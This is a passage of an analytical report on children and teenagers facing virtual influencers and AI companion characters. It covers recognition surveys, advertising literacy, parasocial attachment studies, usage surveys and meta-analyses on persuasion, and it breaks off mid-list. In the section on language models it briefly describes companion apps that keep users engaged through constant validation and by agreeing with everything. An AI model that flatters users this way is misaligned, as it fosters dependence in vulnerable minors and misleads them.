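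People can only report that they followed such an account unknowingly if they found out later, so anyone who was still fooled would have said no, which pushes the figure down. Other factors push it up, because Fullscreen relied on respondents' memories, and they may have counted a heavily retouched human or guessed. At least 22% of them had never heard of CGI influencers before. Some of the answers were surely accurate, since Brud had revealed only that April that Lil Miquela was invented.

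The 42% figure is not believable as an estimate for young people in general, though. It would mean roughly 40 million people aged 13 to 34 in the United States alone, whereas Lil Miquela, one of the most famous virtual influencers, had a little over three million followers worldwide four years later. Either Fullscreen's community was unusually keen on influencers or many of its members were mistaken about whom they had followed. Fullscreen also had an interest in the topic because it relied heavily on influencer marketing, as Tubefilter noted in 2018.

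In a summary on the website of the polling company YouGov, the claim later became that 42% of Gen Z and millennials "can't differentiate" computer-generated influencers from real ones. Fullscreen never ran the recognition test needed to show this. The same summary gives 55% as the share of these generations who had bought something on such an influencer's recommendation, but Fullscreen's figure covered only people who follow such influencers.

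Digiday cites a May 2025 study by the online marketplace Whop in which 40% of Gen Z said they followed a virtual influencer. This may add to the confusion because the figure is close to the old one but has a different meaning. People who tell a pollster that they follow a virtual influencer know that it is virtual.

Neither figure is useful for judging minors. Ages 13 to 17 make up only five of the 22 years that Fullscreen's sample spans, and the infographic does not report them separately.

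### Spotting a paid post

Children start to recognise advertising early, but they recognise some kinds before others. Loose, Hudders and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 children aged 4 to 7 and 35 parents for *A qualitative approach to unravel young children's advertising literacy for YouTube advertising*. The children could recognise television commercials and the adverts that play before YouTube videos, but not influencer marketing.

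The reason seems to be that children of this age go by what they can see and hear. An advert before a video is an interruption, looks different from the video and ends when the video starts. When a YouTuber unpacks a toy, the whole video is the advert, and nothing on screen marks where the selling begins. The children had a simple understanding that adverts are there to sell things, but none reflected on whether that was fair. Their skills improved with age. Children whose parents restricted their media use more seemed to know less about advertising, perhaps only because they had seen less of it.

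Older children still have trouble recognising advertising. In the Revealing Reality interviews, some recognised it when it was obvious, while others struggled when it was part of entertainment or an influencer's content. Keeley wanted products from the cosmetics brands Charlotte Tilbury and Drunk Elephant because she had seen them on YouTube and her older sisters had them. It is hard for a ten-year-old to tell an advert from a recommendation when her sisters already own the product.

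Viewers need more than the ability to recognise an advert. *Insights in adolescents' advertising literacy, perceptions and responses regarding sponsored influencer videos* (van Dam and van Reijmersdal, 2019) uses a three-part division of advertising literacy. Conceptual literacy means noticing that something is an advert and understanding its purpose. Moral literacy is a person's view of whether the practice is acceptable, and attitudinal literacy is the readiness to be sceptical of the advert or to dislike it. The paper also separates what a person knows in general from what comes to mind while watching. A teenager may be able to explain influencer marketing in a classroom but not think about it while watching a favourite creator's video.

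In focus groups with 20 adolescents aged 12 to 16, van Dam and van Reijmersdal found that participants accepted sponsorship and felt compassion for the influencers instead of viewing them critically. This makes some sense with a human influencer, who has to earn a living, but a virtual influencer's fee goes to its operator. A teenager who has not realised that the character is invented may feel compassion for someone who does not exist. This can weaken the teenager's judgement of the advert, even if they recognise it as an advert.

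The adolescents in Mouritzen's groups, aged 12 to 18, also said they could identify persuasive content from influencers. Their parents agreed, but doubted that the adolescents could cope with its influence or fully understand it. These are opinions, as neither group took a test. In the Ofcom research that Advanced Television describes, 81% of adults also felt able to recognise advertising.

None of these studies covers the difficulty that arises when a company owns the virtual influencer promoting its products. Lotte Home Shopping owns Lucy, so it doesn't need to pay anyone when the character recommends something Lotte sells. A child who has learned to ask whether a company paid for a recommendation could therefore fail to recognise it as an advert.

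### Spotting a machine behind the replies

Minors are familiar with chatbots. According to Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI for at least one activity, as had 66% of those aged 16 and 17. As of November 2026, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. The two surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so the difference between 56% and 81% does not measure growth.

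Using chatbots has not given children a clear idea of how they work. Most of the children Revealing Reality interviewed treated ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as more or less interchangeable, and accepted their answers without checking sources. Angus, 13, trusted Google's AI summaries because he thought such a rich company would not risk its reputation on them. Billy, whose mother had not let him download Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, thought such chatbots were "dangerous" and could take over his phone, a belief that would not help him recognise one.

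Some children do understand the most important point, that AI has no feelings. Willow said that it has no emotions or empathy of its own and would probably not be very good at giving advice. She had still asked ChatGPT for help the year before, when she was either asking someone out or breaking up with them.

Teenagers also do not reliably discount a text because a machine wrote it. Ofcom found that 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a human, while 43% would trust it less. A news article is very different from a friendly message, but the result is a reason not to assume that teenagers will become more careful when they learn that a message is automated.

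All of this concerns chatbots that children know to be chatbots. Neither Ofcom's surveys nor the Revealing Reality interviews tested whether children can recognise a chatbot that answers as an influencer, with no automation notice. This is likely to be harder than spotting a generated picture. Influencers' replies to fans are usually short, and "thank you, that made my day" reads the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A text message has no glitches or strange facial expressions for Ben or Keeley to look for. Instant answers at three in the morning might reveal a chatbot, but an operator can program a delay. Taylor's method fails as well, because a private chat has no comment section where someone else can point out that a chatbot is replying.

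## How attachment to a persona forms

Viewers can become fond of a persona they know is artificial, as Kizuna AI's fans did. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of bond with television characters and human influencers, so applying their findings to minors who follow virtual influencers requires some extrapolation.

### From repeated viewing to a bond

Attachment to a persona starts with familiarity. Working out who a new character is takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. A viewer who already knows the character can use that capacity to follow what it is doing. *When Seeing Is Better than Doing*, a paper on preschoolers and touchscreen games, describes a test of this idea with 21-month-old toddlers. They watched a video of either a familiar or an unfamiliar puppet putting cups in order of size and then nesting them. Only the toddlers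 who had watched the familiar puppet did better with real cups than toddlers who had seen neither video.

Repeated contact can make an unknown character matter to a child. *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which toddlers played for three months with a puppet of a character they had never met. Afterwards they learned more from a video of that character than toddlers who had never encountered it, and those who had nurtured the puppet most learned the most. A virtual influencer also starts as a stranger, and its regular posts provide the repeated contact.

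Self-disclosure makes a familiar figure feel close. Li, Liu and Liu, in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* (2026), argue that influencers tell their audiences about their relationships and feelings more often, and in more detail, than earlier celebrities did. Recommendation systems then keep showing viewers the same people, so viewers come to feel they share a history with them. Telling a friend something private is a sign of trust because the speaker could have kept it to themselves. An influencer tells everyone the same thing, and a virtual influencer's writers invent it, but it can still feel personal to someone watching alone on a phone.

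Apparent eye contact has a similar effect. *The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* cites an experiment in which viewers reported more parasocial interaction, and learned more, when the person on screen looked at them. The experiment concerned teaching, so it is only indirect evidence about teenagers watching a fashion account. Operators of virtual personas can easily create this effect, though, because an artist can point a 3D character's eyes at the camera in every frame.

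Finally, attachment can grow when a persona replies, or seems to. The television character Dora the Explorer asks a question, pauses, and carries on as if she had heard the answer. Preschoolers do answer, and Calvert and colleagues cite research in which those who answered such prompts learned more from the programme. But on television, Dora responds the same way whether a child answers correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

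Parents help young children form bonds with characters. Digital Wellness Lab's *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, describes surveys of parents with children aged six months to eight years. The bonds grew through repeated viewing, toys of the character and encouragement from parents. They included the comfort the child took from the character and the belief that it could get hungry or sleepy. Operators of virtual influencers encourage the same kind of belief by showing them eating, having moods and staying up late. A teenager's bond with a virtual influencer probably depends much less on parents, who may not know that the account exists.

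According to the same review, adolescents form parasocial relationships with their favourite influencers, but research on bonds with virtual influencers had only just begun and had studied young adults.

### What followers write to virtual influencers

Comments provide some of the most direct evidence of how people respond to virtual influencers outside a laboratory. In *The Paradox in AI Influencer Engagement*, Park (2026) read about 1,000 comments on roughly 150 Instagram posts by five personas, including Lil Miquela, Rozy and Lu, a Brazilian retailer's character. Park calls them all AI influencers, although most are hand-built 3D characters and one, Sophia, is a physical robot.

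Followers often expressed affection and doubt in the same comment. One told a persona they loved its style, then asked whether it had a physical form. Another asked, "Aren’t you hot?" and warned the character about sunburn. Park describes a "pact of fiction", in which followers know the character is invented and choose to play along. They tended to stop playing along when a post read like corporate advertising. One of Miquela's followers complained about a company trying to be quirky and said they missed real people.

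Some of Park's coding is debatable. Park counted a commenter who compared Miquela with a human model and called "the robot more pretty" as both satisfied and frustrated, because the comment mentions that she is a robot. The comment could just as well be a plain compliment. Park also chose the posts with the most likes and comments, where enthusiastic fans probably gather.

In *Real Talk, Virtual Faces*, Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026) compared 69,498 English-language YouTube comments on three virtual influencers and three human creators with similar content and subscriber numbers. They matched Lil Miquela, for example, with a fashion and lifestyle YouTuber. They used software to label each comment by sentiment and topic.

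About 67% of the comments on the virtual influencers were positive and 12.5% were negative, compared with 77% and 6.7% for the human creators. People discussed whether the figure was artificial in 18.4% of the comments under the virtual influencers' videos and 0.5% of those under the human creators' videos. Of the comments on virtual influencers that discussed this, 28% were positive, 25% were negative, and the rest were neutral, so people who bring up a persona's artificial nature do not necessarily dislike it.

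The gap was much wider on sensitive subjects. Among comments that touched on mental health, 81% were negative under the virtual influencers' videos and 42% under the human creators'. Viewers may resent an invented character talking about depression, or they may have been writing about their own unhappiness, which sentiment software would also label negative. Three pairs are also too few to separate the effect of being virtual from the quirks of particular channels.

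Neither study gives the commenters' ages. Commenters are also a minority of viewers, and a thirteen-year-old who watches every video but never comments does not appear in the data.

### Attachment and well-being

Li and colleagues combined 52 measurements, from 17 studies, of how people's bonds with influencers relate to mental health. They expressed each one as a correlation (r), a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when two things rise together. Stronger parasocial engagement, their term for parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships together, was associated with better outcomes such as life satisfaction (r = 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.55). It was also associated with worse outcomes such as compulsive social media use (r = 0.24, interval 0.08 to 0.38). Based on the squares of these correlations, parasocial engagement shared about 14% of its variation with the good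 outcomes and about 6% with the bad ones.

The averages combine studies with very different results. A rough calculation from the variances that Li and colleagues report puts the correlation in a new study between −0.36 and 0.83 for good outcomes and between −0.33 and 0.68 for bad ones. The link with compulsive use was fairly clear (0.33, interval 0.18 to 0.46), but the link with psychological distress could have been zero (0.17, interval −0.11 to 0.43).

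These findings don't establish what causes what, because 14 of the 17 studies questioned people only once. If a survey finds that fifteen-year-olds who are attached to an influencer are lonelier than others, the attachment may have made them lonelier by keeping them in their bedrooms, or they may have turned to the influencer because they were already lonely. A third factor, such as spending six hours a day on a phone, could also have made both attachment and loneliness more likely.

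Attachment may also correlate with both good and bad outcomes because some people choose higher numbers than others on every questionnaire. They would score high on attachment, life satisfaction and compulsive use, so the three scores would correlate even if the underlying traits were unrelated. Researchers could get closer to an answer by following the same teenagers for a year or two, or by randomly assigning some of them to follow a persona.

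The evidence on minors is thin. The correlation for adolescents, 0.44, was the highest of any age group, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that adolescence may bring both greater benefits and greater risks. But that correlation is based on three measurements. Only one of the 17 samples consisted mostly of minors, 800 Spanish children and teenagers aged 8 to 16, and that study measured three harms: psychological discomfort, problematic use and imitation of dangerous behaviour. These are almost certainly the same three measurements. If so, the review contains evidence that attached minors do worse in some ways but none on whether they also do better.

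The review's three studies of virtual influencers measured well-being but not harm, so their favourable results are weak evidence about the overall balance of benefit and harm. Two studied American adults, and the third studied people in China whose ages the review does not list.

### Replies and the Dora experiments

Calvert and colleagues tested what happens when a character answers one child rather than mostly talking to an audience. They ran three studies with 217 children aged 3 to 6 in the Washington area between December 2015 and October 2017. Nearly all the children were at least four, and most came from well-educated families.

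Each child played a game with Dora on a screen. Groceries for a birthday party came down a conveyor belt, and Dora asked, for example, what three and one make. The game was meant to teach that adding one to a number gives the next number. Dora seemed to understand speech, but she was not an AI. A hidden researcher listened to the child and chose Dora's replies from a preset menu. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz method and use it to test a machine before it can be built.

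Before the game, the children rated their attachment to Dora by pointing at smiley faces. One question was whether they believed what she told them. In the first study, with 50 children, those who felt closer to Dora solved the sums faster, by almost six seconds for each point on a five-point scale. Children who answered more of her maths questions were also faster, but answering her small talk about balloons made no difference. The researchers excluded 12 children from this analysis because they got everything right at the first attempt and so already knew the rule.

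The second study, with 94 children, compared Dora with a woman's voice that gave the same kind of replies without any character on screen. The children were equally quick in both versions. When an experimenter then gave them four similar sums with real objects such as stickers, those who had played with Dora got about half a sum more right on average. The statistical evidence for this modest advantage was not strong (p = 0.04).

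In the third study, all 73 children saw Dora, but only some got replies that depended on what they said. Those children did better on the sums with real objects, and the researchers traced the improvement to their talking more about maths. This is the most important finding for AI characters because it suggests that young children talk more to a character that responds to what they say.

The studies are weaker evidence about attachment itself. The researchers measured attachment before the game, so they did not test whether contingent replies made children fonder of Dora. The link between attachment and faster answers may not be about Dora. Children who rated her highly may simply have been at ease with the adults running the experiment, and children who are at ease answer faster. In the second study the link was borderline, and the analysis included children who had heard only the voice.

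The researchers tested the children's learning straight after the game, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. The prototype was also an early one. The hidden researcher probably understood four-year-olds better than the speech software of the time did, but could reply only with ready-made lines.

In a later project described by the Digital Wellness Lab, Ying Xu, Mark Warschauer and colleagues used real AI to let Elinor, a character from American public television, respond to what children said. Children answered 92.8% of her questions, and 87.8% of their answers were on topic. Those who talked with the responsive Elinor scored higher on a science test than those who watched an ordinary episode. Their advantage over children whose Elinor only paused and pretended to listen, as Dora does on television, was marginal. Much of the teaching benefit may therefore come from getting a child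 to speak at all.

### What a language model adds

The hidden researcher in Calvert's study could respond to children only within a maths game that adults had planned, but a language model can respond to anything a child types, including a message about a row with a parent.

An AI persona can bring up what a user told it in earlier conversations, which a television character could not do. A language model does not remember past conversations by itself, so the operator's software saves details from them and adds them to the model's input before it generates a reply. If a girl mentions a maths test on Monday, the character can ask about it on Wednesday, which feels like proof that somebody was thinking about it in between. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report by Common Sense Media, an American charity that rates media for families, singles out Nomi, an app whose long-term memory gives users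 the illusion of a deepening relationship.

An AI character is also always available. Fans of a human influencer wait for the next post, and the staff who run a virtual influencer go home in the evening, but a teenager who cannot sleep at two in the morning can write to an AI character and get an answer in seconds. The conversation doesn't need to end, since the character never has homework or gets bored.

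Adapting to one user may be the most powerful of these changes. Replika, another companion app, lets users choose their companion's looks and personality. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* cites several experiments in which robots that adjusted to an individual child increased the child's engagement and learning. Those robots adapted to teach, whereas a companion app that adapts to keep a user chatting may learn to agree with everything, which is pleasant but prepares the user poorly for friends who won't always agree. Common Sense Media warns parents that these products keep people engaged partly through constant validation.

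These features build on the steps that form a bond with an influencer. The persona and the user now confide in each other, and the persona responds to what the user says. It is reasonable to infer that memory and constant availability are important, but no experiment described here has isolated either one and measured its effect on a minor's attachment.

### Whether the bond is still one-sided

The sociologists Horton and Wohl described parasocial relationships in the 1950s, when a viewer could know a television presenter well but the presenter could not know that the viewer existed. Li and colleagues still define these bonds as one-sided and unreciprocated. An AI character fits that definition only partly, because it responds to the user and its operator holds a record of what the user has said.

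The bond is better described as lopsided than one-sided. The character does not care how the user is, loses nothing if the user leaves, and cannot choose to stay. Apart from the user, only the operator has a stake in the bond, and its interest may be commercial because attachment can lead to purchases.

Young children may see the bond as mutual. Calvert and colleagues note that they experience even their bonds with television characters that way. The Digital Wellness Lab describes a study in which 18 children aged 5 and 6 lived with a smart speaker for two to three weeks. Eleven said it was alive, because it could talk or sounded like a person. In another study, of children aged 6 to 10, 65% said that a voice assistant could be a friend, but 83% thought it was fine to sell it, so they seem to see it as something between a person and an object.

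Younger children were more likely to want the device's company when they were lonely. The Digital Wellness Lab's review suggests a change at around seven, as children get better at separating fantasy from reality, but it finds no clear age at which a child reliably understands an AI character's limits. Older children usually know that it is a machine but can still be attached to it, as Park's commenters were to virtual influencers they knew were invented.

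### How many minors talk to AI this way

Surveys give very different answers, mainly because they ask different questions. The figures below count only people who chat with AI characters, so they exclude teenagers who just follow virtual influencers such as Lil Miquela.

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It defined AI companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk with whenever they want, and told respondents not to count tools such as homework helpers. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, mainly for entertainment or out of curiosity. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, published by the California School Boards Association, adds that 52% used them at least a few times a month and 13% every day. A third of all teenagers in the survey had used AI companions for social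 interaction or relationships, including practising conversation, emotional support and flirting.

A year later, in March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 about AI of any kind, including ChatGPT and search summaries, for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children surveyed. A quarter of those who had discussed such things with AI, or roughly 8% of all the children surveyed, said that it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

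Ofcom's figures for Britain look lower. It reported in May 2026 that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 who had used AI had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Since 56% had used AI at all, this is about 6% of the whole age group. Ofcom's web summary doesn't mention that the 11% covers only AI users, so it may be misquoted as a figure for all children. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on research linked to the phone company Vodafone and the children's charity NSPCC, in which a third of the children who used chatbots considered them a friend. A third also confided concerns to chatbots that they would not share with parents, teachers or friends.

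| Survey | Who answered | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Americans aged 13 to 17 | AI companions | 72% had used one |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | AI users aged 9 to 17 in the US | AI of any kind | 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it |
| Ofcom, 2026 | AI users aged 8 to 17 in the UK | AI of any kind | 11% had used it as someone to talk to or as a friend |
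| The Star, 2026 | Children who use chatbots | AI chatbots | A third considered them a friend |

The wording probably explains much of the gap. Willow, the 13-year-old in the Revealing Reality interviews, had asked ChatGPT for relationship advice. She would count as having discussed a personal problem with AI, but might well say no if asked whether she used it as a friend. The Ofcom figure is probably closer to the share of children who go to AI for company, and the American 37% closer to the share who have asked it for personal advice, but neither measures attachment.

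### Comfort and practice, dependence and loss

Learning is the benefit with the best evidence because researchers have tested it in experiments, though only with young children and characters designed to teach. A companion app that a teenager finds alone isn't designed to teach.

The evidence that AI companions help teenagers practise social skills is weaker. Almost two in five of the teenagers who used AI companions told Common Sense Media that they had applied skills from conversations with them in real life, such as starting a conversation, apologising or standing up for themselves. These were self-reports, and the survey did not measure whether their skills had improved. A shy teenager may still benefit from rehearsing a difficult conversation with a character that will not laugh at them.

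Comfort is harder to assess because the children who seek it differ from the rest. In the 2026 survey, 45% of AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never did. Among daily AI users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests two explanations, that lonely children turn to AI for support and that relying on AI displaces healthier ways of coping. Li and colleagues argue that a bond with an influencer may benefit people who have little company offline. If both are right, the children with the most to gain from an AI character are also the most likely to come to depend on it.

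Dependence does not look common so far, but the surveys measure it badly. In the 2026 survey, 20% of AI users, and 42% of daily users, said that a month without AI would be very or somewhat hard, though many may have been thinking of homework. In the 2025 survey, which asked specifically about companions, most users spent more time with their friends than with AI. But a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, and nearly a third found such conversations at least as satisfying as those with people. These questions don't distinguish teenagers who like an AI character from those who can't cope without it, as any rule against fostering dependence would have to.

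An AI character can also influence children in ways unrelated to how much time they spend with it. The Digital Wellness Lab describes an early experiment in which a talking doll could sway children's answers about whether it was all right to tease another child, but could not persuade them to open a box they had been told to leave closed.

Loss is the least studied of these risks. Fans of a television series keep the episodes after it ends, but an AI character exists for its user only while the operator runs it, and the operator can change it overnight. Replika removed its explicit content features in 2023 after a backlash. Character.AI, which Common Sense Media calls the most popular companion platform among teenagers, stopped offering open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, after lawsuits that alleged links to teenagers' suicides. Common Sense Media rates every companion platform it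 lists as unacceptable for under-18s, so by its standards the change was overdue. But a fifteen-year-old who had talked to the same character every night for a year lost it because of a company's decision, possibly while relying on it most. None of the surveys here asked minors how they reacted to such a change or whether anyone helped them through it.

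## How personas sell products and shape ideas about appearance

When a virtual influencer praises a face cream, a teenager may buy it because she trusts the character's judgement, or because she is fond of the character and wants what it seems to have. Marketing researchers study these two reasons as credibility and attachment.

### Credibility and attachment

Credibility is whatever makes an audience ready to accept what a speaker says. *Fancying the New Rich and Famous?* (Lou and Kim, 2019) divides an influencer's credibility into expertise, trustworthiness, attractiveness and similarity to the viewer. When an influencer recommends a skin cream, the viewer thinks, more or less, that the influencer knows about skin, seems honest, has good skin and shares the viewer's skin type, so the cream will probably work. If any of these beliefs is wrong, the viewer has less reason to expect the cream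 to work.

Followers who feel attached to a persona reason less about its recommendations. A follower who has watched a persona's life for months takes its recommendation as a tip from a friend, and few people check a friend's qualifications. She may also want the product whatever its quality, because using it makes her feel closer to the persona.

Han and Balabanis (2023), in *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact*, use both routes to explain how influencers affect people. To explain what people do or intend to do, they put more weight on credibility and on the fit between influencer and product, such as a fitness influencer selling running shoes.

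### A claim that cannot be true

Someone who gives a testimonial claims that they used a product and that something happened as a result. A human influencer who says a cream cleared up her skin may or may not be telling the truth, but the same claim from a virtual influencer is false because it has no skin. The claim would be false even if everyone on the operator's staff had tried the cream and loved it, because the "I" in the testimonial doesn't refer to a real person.

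A virtual influencer can truthfully say that a cream contains zinc or costs twelve euros, but it has never used the cream. This matters most for what marketers call experience products, such as food and cosmetics, which buyers can judge only by using them, so before buying they rely on somebody else's experience. Clothes are a mixed case. When Sidus puts Rozy's head on a human model's body, a real person wore the dress, so the picture shows how it fits that person.

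Whether a false testimonial deceives viewers depends on what they believe about the speaker. An adult who hears a cartoon rabbit praise a snack knows that the rabbit has not eaten it. But a thirteen-year-old who takes a photorealistic character for a real woman has no reason to doubt that she has used a cream she recommends.

Virtual influencers may also hurt advertisers. Ham, who studies advertising at the University of Florida, warns that very human-like ones in posts about food may make viewers uneasy instead of interested.

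### Virtual against human influencers

Some experiments have found human influencers more persuasive than virtual ones, while others have found them less persuasive or about equally persuasive. Three recent meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, also seem to disagree.

Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers*, pooled 571 effect sizes from 135 experiments. About half of the experiments compared human influencers with virtual ones, and the rest compared them with alternatives such as a celebrity or a brand's own post. They concluded that human influencers work better than virtual ones.

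The web appendix to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* gives average correlations with and without the virtual comparisons. A positive number means the human influencer did better. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two that counts every experiment equally.

| Outcome | All alternatives | Without virtual influencers | Implied human advantage over virtual influencers |
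|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.23 | 0.19 | about 0.27 |
| Attitude to the advert | 0.15 | 0.11 | about 0.17 |
| Attitude to the brand | 0.13 | 0.07 | about 0.18 |
| Engagement (likes, shares, comments) | 0.14 | 0.21 | about 0.09 |
| Purchase intention | 0.11 | 0.12 | about 0.10 |

Virtual influencers therefore seem to trail human influencers most on credibility and much less on viewers' keenness to buy. If one viewer of a human influencer and one viewer of a virtual influencer are picked at random, a correlation of 0.27 means that the human influencer's viewer gives the higher credibility rating about 65 times in 100. A correlation of 0.10 means that the human influencer's viewer is keener to buy about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

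Moji Barari and colleagues also estimated how much of human influencers' advantage in purchase intention comes from credibility and attractiveness. Human influencers scored 0.23 higher on credibility than the alternatives, and credibility had an effect of 0.38 on purchase intention, which gives 0.23 × 0.38 ≈ 0.09. The same calculation for attractiveness gives 0.10 × 0.23 ≈ 0.02. Together these account for the whole advantage of 0.11, leaving no direct effect. If that holds for virtual influencers, an operator who makes a character more believable will also sell more.

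*A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers* (Chu, Looi and Liu, 2026) reached a milder conclusion from 46 experiments. Viewers liked virtual influencers and their messages less, but were as willing to act on the messages and did so as often. The gap appeared when the virtual influencer's follower count was low or hidden, and was negligible when it was high. Viewers saw human-like characters more favourably than anime-like ones and had stronger intentions to act on their messages, but other outcomes were about the same. An earlier version, *Integrating frameworks in human-computer interaction* (Looi, Chu and Liu, 2025), covered 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found virtual influencers generally less persuasive than human ones, particularly on perceptions and attitudes.

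These results are more alike than their headlines suggest. Both research teams find a clear gap in how people judge the influencer but little or no gap in what they intend to buy. A difference as small as 0.10 can appear or disappear depending on which experiments are included, and that choice varies. Moji Barari and colleagues coded five experiments from a paper about pet influencers as virtual. Human influencers did worse in those experiments, so leaving them out would probably widen the human lead.

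The third meta-analysis, *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* and combines 186 effect sizes from 76 studies with 64,545 participants. It examines what makes one virtual influencer sell better than another, and it excludes experiments that compared virtual with human influencers, so it can't show which of the two sells better. Human-likeness had an effect of 0.43 on credibility and a direct effect of 0.25 on purchase intention. Credibility had a small direct effect on purchase intention (0.10) and a larger indirect effect through engagement and favourable attitudes (0.36).

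Its figures look far larger than those of Moji Barari and colleagues. Credibility correlated with purchase intention at 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the size of the influencer's following. But many such correlations compare two answers on the same questionnaire, so people who give high scores to everything inflate them. Experiments in which one group sees a human influencer and another sees a virtual one avoid this problem and usually find smaller effects.

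The two 2026 meta-analyses also appear to contradict each other on follower counts, but they can both be right because they tested different effects. *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?*, which calls follower counts unimportant, tested whether a big following strengthens the link between factors such as credibility and buying. Chu and colleagues tested whether a big following closes the gap between virtual and human influencers.

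We can learn little about attachment from these findings. *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* left out parasocial interaction because too few studies reported the necessary numbers. Jain, one of the three researchers on the 2025 meta-analysis, says in the Foster School of Business's *Are Influencers Effective Marketers?* that the analysis captures only short-term effects. Participants who see a stranger's post once don't have the years that a follower of Lil Miquela may have had to grow fond of her.

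It is even less informative about minors. Participants in the 2025 meta-analysis were 30.7 years old on average. No experiment that reported an average age had one below 20, and the averages in those on virtual influencers ranged from 21 to 45. A sample that averages 21 may include a few seventeen-year-olds, but nobody could work out their results from these figures. In *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?*, credibility seemed to matter slightly more to older consumers, but that result disappeared once the researchers corrected for having run 44 tests, about two of which would be expected to look significant by chance.

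### Health advice from Ava

The participants in the *Artificial presence, real-life influence* experiment were closer in age to the young audiences this report covers. In October 2021, researchers at the University of Vienna recruited 443 people in the United Kingdom aged 16 to 26, with an average age of 21.5. Each saw three Instagram posts in which an invented influencer called Ava explained what insomnia is, described how it affected her days and told followers what she does about it.

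Everyone saw the same words, but the pictures came in three versions. One group saw unedited photographs of a real woman, another saw photographs that the researchers had altered in Photoshop to look computer-made, and the third saw cartoon versions. No version carried a label. Participants then rated statements such as "I feel emotionally connected to the influencer" and said whether they intended to live more healthily to avoid sleep problems.

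Parasocial interaction was strongest with the real woman. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.31 points lower for the altered photographs (about a fifth of a standard deviation) and 0.59 points lower for the cartoon (about two fifths). Each extra point of parasocial interaction was associated with a 0.28-point increase in intention to follow healthy habits. The researchers concluded that computer-made influencers have limited persuasive power, at least on health.

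The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Lower parasocial interaction should have reduced intention for the altered photographs by about 0.31 × 0.28 ≈ 0.09 points. But the researchers also estimated a direct effect of 0.19 points in the opposite direction, which was not statistically significant. The total difference is therefore about +0.10 for the altered photographs, and the same calculation gives −0.04 for the cartoon. Both are close to zero on a seven-point scale. All three Avas were about equally persuasive, although participants felt closer to the real one.

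The link between closeness and intention is also limited evidence that one causes the other, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not how close people felt. Someone who already cares about sleep may both warm to Ava and plan to drink less coffee. People with sleep problems did feel closer to her, whichever version they saw.

The experiment shows that a false testimonial depends little on the technology. The researchers point out that computer-made influencers cannot have health problems. But Ava was fictitious in every version, so the story paired with the real woman's photographs was invented too. Participants who saw those photographs had no way to know that.

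Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds took part, but the researchers did not report their results separately. Age made no detectable difference to parasocial interaction within the sample, which gives slight support for applying the result to older teenagers but none for applying it to twelve-year-olds.

### Teenagers and the influencers they follow

The closest evidence on teenagers is about human influencers. In July 2019 Lou and Kim surveyed 500 Americans aged 10 to 19 through a commercial panel. Parents of those under 18 passed on the link and could explain questions to the youngest. Respondents had to follow at least one influencer and name a favourite. Lou and Kim excluded those who named film stars, footballers or politicians, which left 415 respondents with an average age of 15.

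These adolescents were strongly attached, scoring 5.83 out of 7 on a scale with items such as feeling comfortable, "as if I am with a friend". Attachment was stronger when they found the influencer similar to themselves (0.28), attractive (0.24), trustworthy (0.22) and entertaining (0.17). Whether the posts were informative made no difference. The numbers in brackets are standardised path coefficients, which show how much one score changes with another when the other factors stay the same.

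Attachment was in turn associated with materialism (0.30) and with the intention to buy what the influencer promoted (0.34). Materialism meant agreeing with statements such as "I'd be happier if I could afford to buy more things". A small part of the link between attachment and intention to buy, about 0.05, was indirect, through materialism.

This was a one-time survey, so causation may run the other way. A fourteen-year-old who already loves shopping may seek out influencers who post about it. Of those surveyed, 40% followed lifestyle influencers. The sample leaves out adolescents who follow nobody and includes some 18- and 19-year-olds.

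Parents' actions made no measurable difference to attachment. Adolescents whose parents talked with them about social media were slightly less materialistic, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Those whose parents set rules were more eager to buy (0.15). Rules may increase the desire to buy, or parents may set more rules for children who keep asking for things.

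It is reasonable to extend these findings to virtual influencers, but this is untested. An operator can choose a character's face, age and hobbies to give it the attractiveness and similarity that were associated with attachment. Sidus did much the same when it built Rozy to appeal to Gen Z. Trustworthiness is harder to design honestly, since the character's whole biography is invented. The Vienna experiment suggests that attachment to a human-looking character would be slightly weaker than attachment to a person.

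### Comparing oneself with a generated body

Influencers also show viewers what a desirable body looks like. For example, a fifteen-year-old girl who likes workout videos might see a clip of an AI-generated fitness model.

1. She notices the model's body, which the operator chose because it attracts attention.
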